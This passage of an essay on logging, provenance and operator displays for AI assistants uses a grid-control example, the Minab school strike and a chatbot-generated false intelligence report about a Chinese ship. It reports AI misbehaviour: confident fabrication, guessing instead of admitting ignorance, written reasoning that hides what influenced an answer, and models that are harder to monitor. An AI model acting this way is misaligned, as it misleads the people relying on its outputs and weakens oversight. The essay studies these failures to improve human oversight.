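| Disposition | 14:10, acted on; approved by Ortiz. Reason: no free remedy, the move is reversible, and waiting leaves no margin |
| Action | Orders to plants 14:11; output changing from 14:12; complete 14:22 |
| Outcome | Line B stayed in service. Recalculated with real demand and without the move, its loss at 14:22 would have put Line A at 101% |
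| Follow-up | Substation 7 meter reported to maintenance (Lindqvist), due 18:00, fixed 16:40. Malik's remark sent to the forecasting team, reply due Friday |

Software can fill in most of these fields. Operators have to write only the results of their checks, the dissent, the reason and the fault reports, which total well under a hundred words.

The entry shows that the true figure was 101%, not the forecast 103%. Malik was therefore right that the forecast was too high, but Ortiz was still right to move the generation because 101% is over the limit. The forecasting team can use Malik's remark even though it did not change the decision.

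The last field is easy to leave out because it doesn't affect the decision at 14:10. But if nobody tells maintenance about the meter, the next shift's assistant will use the same outdated reading, and another operator will have to rediscover the fault.

### What "acknowledged 14:03" leaves out

If only those two words and the name Jensen survived, a reader could not tell the afternoon in the table from one on which Jensen clicked while on the telephone and forgot about the warning, or one on which Ortiz read it, thought the forecast too high and refused to move anything.

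Other records would help an investigator to choose between these stories. The plants' output data would show whether generation moved, and the meter archive would show that Substation 7 had stopped reporting. If the centre records its telephone lines, the call to the substation would be there too. But the investigator would still be unable to say:

- whether Jensen could see how old the reading was
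- how confident the assistant claimed to be
- whether anyone had looked for a cheaper remedy
- whether anyone had objected, and on what grounds
- whether Ortiz learned of the warning in time to do anything about it

Rerunning the software would not settle the matter if the supplier had updated it since, because the result would show what the new version advises.

Suppose that Ortiz had refused, and that Line B had failed at 14:25 and blacked out the city. The bare entry would name only Jensen as having known about the danger for 22 minutes. Operators therefore have their own reasons to want a full record.

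### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI across the economy, will make part of such a record compulsory. Its heaviest duties fall on uses that it classes as high-risk, and several of these belong in operations centres:

- **Emergency calls.** This covers software that evaluates or classifies calls, or that helps to dispatch police, fire and medical services or set their priorities. The Copenhagen software would probably qualify.
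- **Infrastructure.** This covers safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- **Remote biometric identification.** A police control room does this when it compares faces from street cameras with a database.

Air traffic control is not on the list and has its own EU safety rules. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so an assistant that sorts alerts in a network security centre would usually fall outside the list too. The 14:02 assistant is harder to classify because it only advises. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it merely prepares a decision for a person, and the supplier might argue that this exception applies. But the exception doesn't cover software that materially influences the decision, and an assistant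 surely does so when it gives a single option to an operator with 20 minutes to spare.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could run targeting software without keeping any of the logs that the Act requires of an ambulance service.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus" postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. As of December 2026, no ambulance service or grid company has to keep logs under these rules yet.

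Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people spot risks, follow how the system performs after its sale and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

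The rules are strictest for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Names alone don't prove that the second person checked the match independently. If the log also recorded the time of each confirmation, a second confirmation two seconds after the first would be a reason to ask whether they had.

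For all other high-risk uses, none of the three articles requires a record of what was on the screen, who read it, what they decided or why. A grid company could probably comply by storing only the software's events and leaving out everything Jensen, Malik and Ortiz did. Priem thinks the Act will require more in practice. Its article on human oversight requires overseers to be able to override or stop the system, and Priem argues that an organisation can prove this only by showing that an override or stop was still possible when the person acted. No court has tested that reading, because the duties do not yet apply.

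Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European one, EN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, while the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only the logging of AI systems. Both were still drafts in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement and gave the delay in standards as a main reason. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act only after the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, so publication by ISO would not be enough. Until then, a centre has to decide for itself what "events" means.

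The six-month minimum suits faults that show themselves quickly. In Minab, the most important note was more than six years old when it mattered.

### Minab: what is established

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, the authorities had just announced that schools were closing because of the war. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children, and many had not yet arrived when the missiles hit.

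The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls had blue and pink paint. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that a person without access to secret intelligence could have learned that the building was a school.

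Counts of the dead differ, partly because about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. By October Airwars had names for 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and treated that as a minimum. An older passage in the same record gives 152 and 117. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the Iranian total from 168 to 156. The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above, although many reports called it a girls' school.

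The higher figures are mostly from the first weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian officials quoted by The New York Times put the toll at 175 or more, as did The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Other outlets cited the same media for a total of 168, so the sum of 182 may come from a misunderstanding.

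The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack on the base next to the school. But a verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting that base, and The New York Times notes that no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Officials told the paper that the military's preliminary inquiry found that the United States had fired on the school by mistake.

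### The note that stayed in another tool

Everything known about how the mistake arose comes from unnamed officials and people briefed on the inquiry. They say the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, gave Central Command data that labelled the building as military, and that officers there used this data to draw up the coordinates.

An intelligence analyst had already recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow* gives a slightly different version, from The New York Times, in which at least one analyst alerted a colleague. Both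 versions may be true, but in neither did the concern reach anyone who changed the entry.

Staff reviewed the building several times after that and confirmed it as a target each time. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern, and how a report then leads to a fresh review of the target. If doubts about an entry had stayed attached to it until a named person resolved them, as an alarm stays active until someone deals with it, each reviewer would have had to consider the analyst's note before confirming the target.

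The repeated reviews may even have done harm, because each one gave the entry a more recent date without adding newer evidence. A target record therefore needs two dates, one for the last review and one for the newest evidence the reviewer looked at. Similarly, the warning in the grid log is from 14:02, but one of its readings is from 13:50.

The data or images were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence had been up for at least three years by then, so old images alone may not explain the error. Either the military label was older than the images, or someone looked at the images and did not see a school.

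The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. According to The Decoder, its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed to long-standing deficiencies. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Connecting the databases would not have helped much without people to read the information they shared.

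A similar failure had occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps to identify the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin".

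### The warnings that did arrive

Routing is only part of the explanation. Cohen reports that the databases also contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Common Dreams, citing the same CNN reporting, also attributes this account to three sources. If the account is right, a warning did reach people with the authority to stop the strike, and they went ahead.

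The two warnings were very different, however. The one that reached commanders was about old intelligence on targets in Iran, and it gave a commander who wanted to start a campaign on time no particular reason to single out this building. The analyst's note described what had changed at one site. A commander might still have ignored it, but ignoring evidence that a building is no longer military is much harder to defend than accepting that some of the data are old. Because the note did not reach commanders, they had only the weaker warning.

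Reviewers may or may not have checked the target one last time. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that reviewers normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. A reviewer who saw only the current image might not have noticed anything odd, because the new wall and entrance are noticeable mainly when compared with an older one.

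The record of the strike itself was then blocked too. Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost at once that a missile had hit the school's site. Investigators interviewed the service members involved, and Central Command received the findings in April. But according to Cohen's sources, the command allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have learned from them. No one had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment either, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official disputed the criticism, saying the formal inquiry replaced that stage and took longer because the failures went back years.

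On 13 July, senators demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On 15 October, seven and a half months after the strike, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its report until after the November elections. Who should be held accountable for the strike is a separate question, but it is hard to settle while the record is withheld.

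### What part AI played

Nobody has shown publicly whether AI helped select the school, but Central Command used AI heavily in the campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports senior officials as saying that the command relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times and Defense One describe a more limited role, with Claude helping to identify points of interest.

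Officials told the same paper in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources also blamed people. Those accounts fit what emerged later about the 2019 note, but they explain only where the false label came from, not what happened to it afterwards. If a ranking program received a building labelled as a naval facility, it would have ranked it as one. Software could have moved the school up the list, or left less time for somebody to check it, even if it did not make the original mistake. It is also possible that planners took the whole base from an old list and that Maven made no difference.

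Anthropic apparently doesn't know either. Amnesty International USA complained on 25 June that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. A log of the kind described above would settle most of this by showing whether Maven recommended the site, what rank the site had, which label and date the user saw, and how long the page was open. Central Command has not published such a log, if it has one.

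### What changed in Maven, and what it cannot correct

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which credits Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts get more information from public sources and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

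These changes address the fault directly. The school had a website, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. A program that compares every target with public maps and listings would have had a good chance of flagging it. But the program should only flag such a site and leave the judgement to a person. If it dropped every building listed as a school, an enemy who knew this could protect a barracks by listing it as one.

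Analysts can check the flags if there are not too many of them. The Decoder cites a figure of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. If the software flagged 5% of 3,000, analysts would have 150 sites to examine. At 20 minutes each, that would take 50 hours, or about six people working one shift. At 50%, it would take 500 hours, and commanders in a hurry would again be tempted to bypass the warnings. The Pentagon has not published what share of targets Maven now flags or what share of those flags prove correct.

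Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building in Minab today and an analyst removes that building from the plan, the old label stays in the database, where another command, or the same one a year later, can retrieve it. Like the 2019 note, the flag would then be correct but stored in a different tool from the entry it contradicts.

To prevent this, every flag that an analyst confirms should go automatically to the person who maintains the database entry, with a deadline, and the entry should be visibly marked as disputed in every system that copies it. A commander could still order a strike on a disputed site, but only after recording a disposition and a reason. None of these steps requires AI.

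### What logging costs

If a log is detailed enough to reconstruct a decision, managers can also use it to monitor staff. It could show that Jensen spent 40 seconds on the wrong page at 14:05, and a manager could use a year of such entries to rank operators by speed. Operators who expect this have a reason to check less carefully, by clicking quickly and avoiding pages that would make them look unsure.

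Centres can reduce the problem by recording the state of the warning and the screen, without using cameras or counting keystrokes, and by deciding in advance who may read the entries and for what purpose. International aviation rules similarly restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings outside accident investigations, so that pilots will go on speaking freely. Such protection can't be absolute, because it should not shield an operator who ignored warnings on purpose.

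Staff who fear blame also write defensively. "All relevant information reviewed, no concerns" takes five seconds to type and fits every warning, but an investigator learns nothing from it. In the forum discussion that Phiri began, Mototsugu Shiraki proposed a record with four parts, covering the question to be decided, the aim, the limits of the person's authority and the reasoning. Shiraki argued that if nobody writes down the aim at the time, people can later adjust the reason to fit the outcome. That danger is real, but staff may fill four compulsory boxes with stock phrases. It would be better to ask for one factual claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Switching Line C would overload a transformer", which a colleague can check the next morning.

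Operators should have to write a reason only for warnings about possible serious harm. At the alarm standards' limit of 12 warnings an hour, one desk produces about 105,000 entries a year. Spending two minutes writing about each would take up 24 minutes of every hour. For the other warnings, it is enough for the software to keep its automatic record and for the operator to record with one click how the warning was handled.

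Few people will read 105,000 entries. Remy Wehrung, another participant in the forum, expects organisations to hand the job to AI agents that capture the context of each decision and check that oversight took place. Shiraki replied that such agents can confirm that somebody completed a step but can't supply reasons that nobody recorded. The agents could still search the entries. A supervisor might receive a weekly list, oldest first, of warnings that operators rejected and that later proved correct, deferrals past their new time, and reported faults still open. Such a list for the American target database, if it had included the analyst's tool, could have shown the note about Minab every week from 2019 until someone dealt with it.

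## What must an operator be able to see in order to interpret an output?

The people who approved the strike in Minab never received the evidence that the building was a school. The false report about a Chinese ship, from the same war, easily reached commanders in a form they were used to trusting. They had forces on the move before anyone looked closely at the evidence for it.

### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

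Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Other summaries give more of the steps than Keating's. The fullest are Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

1. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
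2. The chatbot combined material from open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases.
3. It concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. This was wrong, and the analyst did not notice.
4. The analyst used AI a second time, to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
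5. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

The account rests on four anonymous sources. Two described the boarding party and two described the aircraft, according to the passage of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only one said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying,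 or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* treats it as an invention. But the chatbot could also have misread a real entry in the manifest, perhaps a part with both civilian and nuclear uses, or repeated a claim from a bad source. If the claim was invented, a reader who looked for its source would find nothing. To catch a misreading, the reader needs to see the original entry next to the interpretation. A bad source is harder to spot because the claim matches it, so the reader also needs to know where the source's information came from.

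### Where the evidence went missing

Provenance is the record of the sources, dates and processing steps that produced an output. In this case it probably began to disappear at the second step. If a paragraph mixes information from a trade website and an intercepted message, a reader can't tell which source supports the claim about the cargo unless the software keeps the two apart.

Uncertainty disappeared at the third step. "The manifest lists this part" is an observation that anyone with access can check. "The ship is carrying nuclear components" is an inference from that observation. It may be likely or unlikely, and there are competing explanations. Once the report stated the inference as fact, commanders had no reason to ask how likely it was.

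The fourth step hid both losses. Military decision-makers treat the standard format as a sign of reliability because someone used to have to weigh the sources to fill it in. Software can now fill it in without weighing them. The report is not public, so it may have contained caveats that readers skipped. But officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked closer, so it can't have been obvious.

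A label reading "produced with AI" would have helped only a little. The analyst used AI twice, and the second use, for formatting, would have been harmless if the content had been right. Where most reports pass through a language model at some stage, readers would see the label so often that they would stop noticing it. The label has to specify which step the AI performed, for example "a chatbot identified the cargo, and no person has checked this against the manifest".

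The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate the underlying intelligence from their own judgements and consider alternatives. Schuler writes, however, that CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying AI-generated information. The Maritime Executive adds that comparable errors had happened before.

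Three senators asked for investigations of the ship report and of Minab. They said standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors" (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). No standard can guarantee that, just as none can guarantee reports free of human error. But an inspector could enforce a narrower rule that every factual claim in a report must link to a source that a named person has opened.

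### Five things to put on the screen

The ship case suggests that the first thing an operator needs to see before relying on an output is the observation, separate from the inference drawn from it. In that case, the operator would see the manifest entry in its original wording, with the chatbot's interpretation below it and labelled as such.

Second, an operator must be able to see the source and age of each observation. The entry for the school in Minab was repeatedly renewed, which shows why the display should give the age of the evidence rather than the date of the latest review. The display should also count reports with the same origin as one source. If the false report had gone into a database and another assistant had cited it in a second report the next day, a commander would have had two documents that agreed, both based on the same misreading of one manifest.

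The third thing an operator must see is a confidence figure that someone has checked against actual results. The fourth is the alternatives, either other explanations of the evidence or other ways to respond. Commanders planning to board the ship mainly needed other explanations, such as machine parts for a factory. The grid operator at 14:02 mainly needed other responses, because the assistant had shown only one.

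Last, the operator must be able to see what would change the conclusion. This is often the most useful information for someone in a hurry, because it shows them what to check next. For the ship, it might have been a single call to an expert who could recognise the part.

The table applies all five to the invented warning about Line A, using the same figures as the log entry.

| What the operator needs | On the 14:02 screen |
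|---|---|
| Measured | Flows on both lines at 14:01. **Substation 7 last reported at 13:50** |
| Calculated | If Line B failed now, Line A would carry 96% of its limit (check of 14:00) |
| Forecast | By 14:22 the same failure would put Line A at 103% (demand forecast of 13:45) |
| Confidence | 80%. Of the last 50 warnings at this level, 39 proved right |
| Other explanations | The demand forecast ran high on the last two afternoons |
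| Other responses | Switch Line C: free, but would overload a transformer |
| What would change this | A new check at 14:08 that puts Line A below 97.5% |

The last row comes from simple arithmetic. The forecast has Line A's figure rising seven points in 22 minutes, but a four-point rise would take it to the limit. If the figure rose steadily by four points over those 22 minutes, it would be about 97.5% after eight minutes, at 14:08. A lower figure at that time would mean that demand was climbing too slowly to overload the line by 14:22. The operator can check this with ordinary software, without understanding how the assistant makes its forecasts.

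This screen is more crowded than one showing only "Move 200 MW". A centre can put some details one click away, but not those that could reverse the decision. In the original version of the example, the age of the readings was one click away, and an operator short of time might never have seen it.

### Why a 99% accurate warning can be wrong 99 times in 100

Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. When something is that rare, even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false.

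Suppose an assistant watches a million contacts, meaning ships, aircraft or anything else a sensor picks up. One in 10,000 is hostile. The assistant flags 99% of the hostile contacts and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings, about 1%, are true. Yet the supplier can honestly advertise the assistant as 99% accurate, because it classifies 990,000 of the million contacts correctly. An operator who hears "99%" may think there is a 99% chance that the warning on the screen is real. That chance depends on the base rate (the share of all contacts that are hostile), which the supplier's figure doesn't include.

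A short formula gives the same result. After a warning, the odds that a contact is hostile equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the assistant is to flag a hostile contact than a harmless one. Here the ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The odds before the warning are 1 to 9,999, so afterwards they are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

The warning is still useful because it raises the estimated chance that a contact is hostile almost a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%. That justifies another look at the contact, but hardly an armed boarding.

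A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first. If another sensor with the same accuracy examined all 10,098 flagged contacts, it would flag about 98 hostile and 100 harmless ones again, so the chance that a contact flagged by both is hostile would rise from 1% to nearly 50%. A third independent check would bring it to about 99%. But if the second check used the same manifest or the same faulty meter, it would repeat many of the first one's mistakes, and the chance would stay close to 1%. This difference is a reason to count sources by origin.

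The chance that a warning is true also depends on how common hostile contacts are, even if the software stays the same. If one contact in 100 is hostile, exactly half of the same assistant's warnings are true. An assistant tuned on exercises full of simulated attackers will give too many false warnings where attacks are rare, much as Patriot did over Iraq. The centre has to supply the local base rate of hostile contacts and update it when conditions change.

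That rate is often a guess. Nobody knows, for example, how many ships carry nuclear components, because successful smugglers don't appear in the statistics. A display can show a range instead, such as between one in 500 and one in 20 warnings like this one being likely to be real. Even a rough range would stop an operator from reading a warning as near-certain.

The volume of warnings is also a problem. At the alarm standards' long-term limit of 12 warnings an hour, a single desk would need 35 days of round-the-clock work to get through 10,098 warnings, with the 99 real ones scattered among them. An operator who dismissed every warning would be right 99% of the time.

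### What a confidence figure can and cannot show

For the assistant in the million-contact example, a calibrated display would put about 1% beside each warning, not 99%.

Calibration alone doesn't make an assistant useful. If 0.01% of contacts are hostile, software that gives every contact a 0.01% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an operator tell one contact from another. A centre therefore also has to check whether the software gives high probabilities to real problems and low ones to false alarms.

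It also needs enough cases. If 16 of 20 warnings at the 80% level proved right, the true rate could still be anywhere between about 58% and 92%. With 160 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. Showing the count beside the percentage, as in the table for 14:02, lets the operator see how much evidence supports it.

Confidence figures from a language model need checking against outcomes more than those from most software, because the model can write "80% confident" as it writes any other phrase, and the number has no fixed connection to past results. Until the centre has done this check, the display should leave the figures out or mark them as untested.

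### How often do leading models guess?

A more basic skill is declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this skill by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. One measure, the "hallucination rate", is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

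The rates varied enormously in late 2026. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Company | Tested | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
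| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

The settings differed between models. For example, the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 59% and 4%.

A rate of 59% means that when the model doesn't give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declines, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, so an operator who receives an answer from it has a 28% chance of getting a wrong one. The second, with a rate of 4%, gives only one or two wrong answers, so the chance is about 3% and the model is much safer to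 rely on.

A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. A model that refused every question would never guess, but it would be useless. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate in September, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, came second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy but still guessed on most of what it didn't know.

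In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so comparisons over time need care. The company also reports that the scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points on average between published and secret questions, which makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the published answers. Artificial Analysis reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that when the test began, a year before the easy questions were removed, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

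These figures are not error rates for an operations centre, because the test consists of factual questions, whereas the chatbot in the ship case drew a wrong conclusion from documents it was given. A centre can run a closer test on its own material by giving the assistant 200 questions whose answers are not in the supplied documents and counting how often it responds that the answer is missing.

The screen also needs a place to report that something could not be identified. A standard report has a field for the conclusion, and both people and software tend to fill in the fields they are given. If "cargo not identified" had been an ordinary option, the analyst would at least have had an easy way to report it.

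### Why the assistant's reasoning may not be its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an operator may not be able to catch a bad conclusion by reading it. The model does its calculations on long lists of numbers inside the network, and the written steps are one product of those calculations. Training mostly rewards correct answers and text that people approve of, which does not guarantee that the written steps match the internal ones.

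*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum along one internal path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it clearly explained a method it had not used, the one taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

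Another Anthropic team (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints about the answer to test questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

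Newer models have replaced all of these. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, though no other method can yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning.

Operators can still use an assistant's reasons if they treat them as claims to check. An operator can look up whether "Line A stood at 96% in the 14:00 check" is true, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation. A reason like "After weighing all the factors, a transfer is the most prudent option" can't be checked this way because it cites no specific facts.

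### Three levels of transparency

Researchers were studying what a machine should show its operator long before language models. The most influential scheme comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, published in 2014 by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. It sets out what an agent would have to show to support each part of an operator's situational awareness, from the present state to the likely future.

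- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing or proposing, and its goal. In the grid case, it proposes moving 200 megawatts to protect Line A.
- Level 2 adds why. Losing Line B would push Line A to 103% of its limit, and the agent has taken certain constraints into account.
- Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how sure it is. It might show Line A's load after the move, with the chance that the forecast is wrong.

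The scheme fits four of the five items on the redrawn screen fairly well. The fifth, provenance, has no level of its own, probably because the scheme grew out of work on robots and vehicles, where operators mainly needed an explanation of the agent's plan. With a chatbot that draws on both websites and intercepts, the origin of a claim matters at least as much.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the levels. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles through 24 missions, and for each mission an agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. They completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In each set of eight, the agent's preferred plan was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

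As the display showed more, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more, but their decision time and workload did not increase. Someone who always accepted the preferred plan would have been right in only 15 of the 24 missions, so the improvement can't have come from blind acceptance alone.

Two features of the experiment favoured transparency. The participants had information that the agent had not taken into account, so they could compare its reasons with what they knew. The agent was also wrong 37.5% of the time, which is often enough to keep them alert. An operator whose assistant fails once a month may read the same display much less carefully.

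More information did not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy while an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave its reason, participants who had little other information were less likely to accept bad suggestions. When it also showed how old its information was, but not what the age meant, they became more complacent again.

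That is a problem for the proposal to show the age of data on every screen. The reason is probably that "one hour old" is ambiguous, since an hour matters a great deal for a moving vehicle and hardly at all for a bridge. The display should therefore show what the age means as well as the age itself. On the grid screen, "last reported at 13:50" would be clearer with "normally every minute" beside it.

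In a later review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) found that transparency tended to improve situational awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

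In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

Even a fully visible calculation can hinder the person using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

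In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a controlled experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A display that removes contradictions to make the text read better therefore hides one of the few signs of error that people notice.

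Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The ship report may have had the same weakness, since the second use of AI made the text look more professional without adding evidence.

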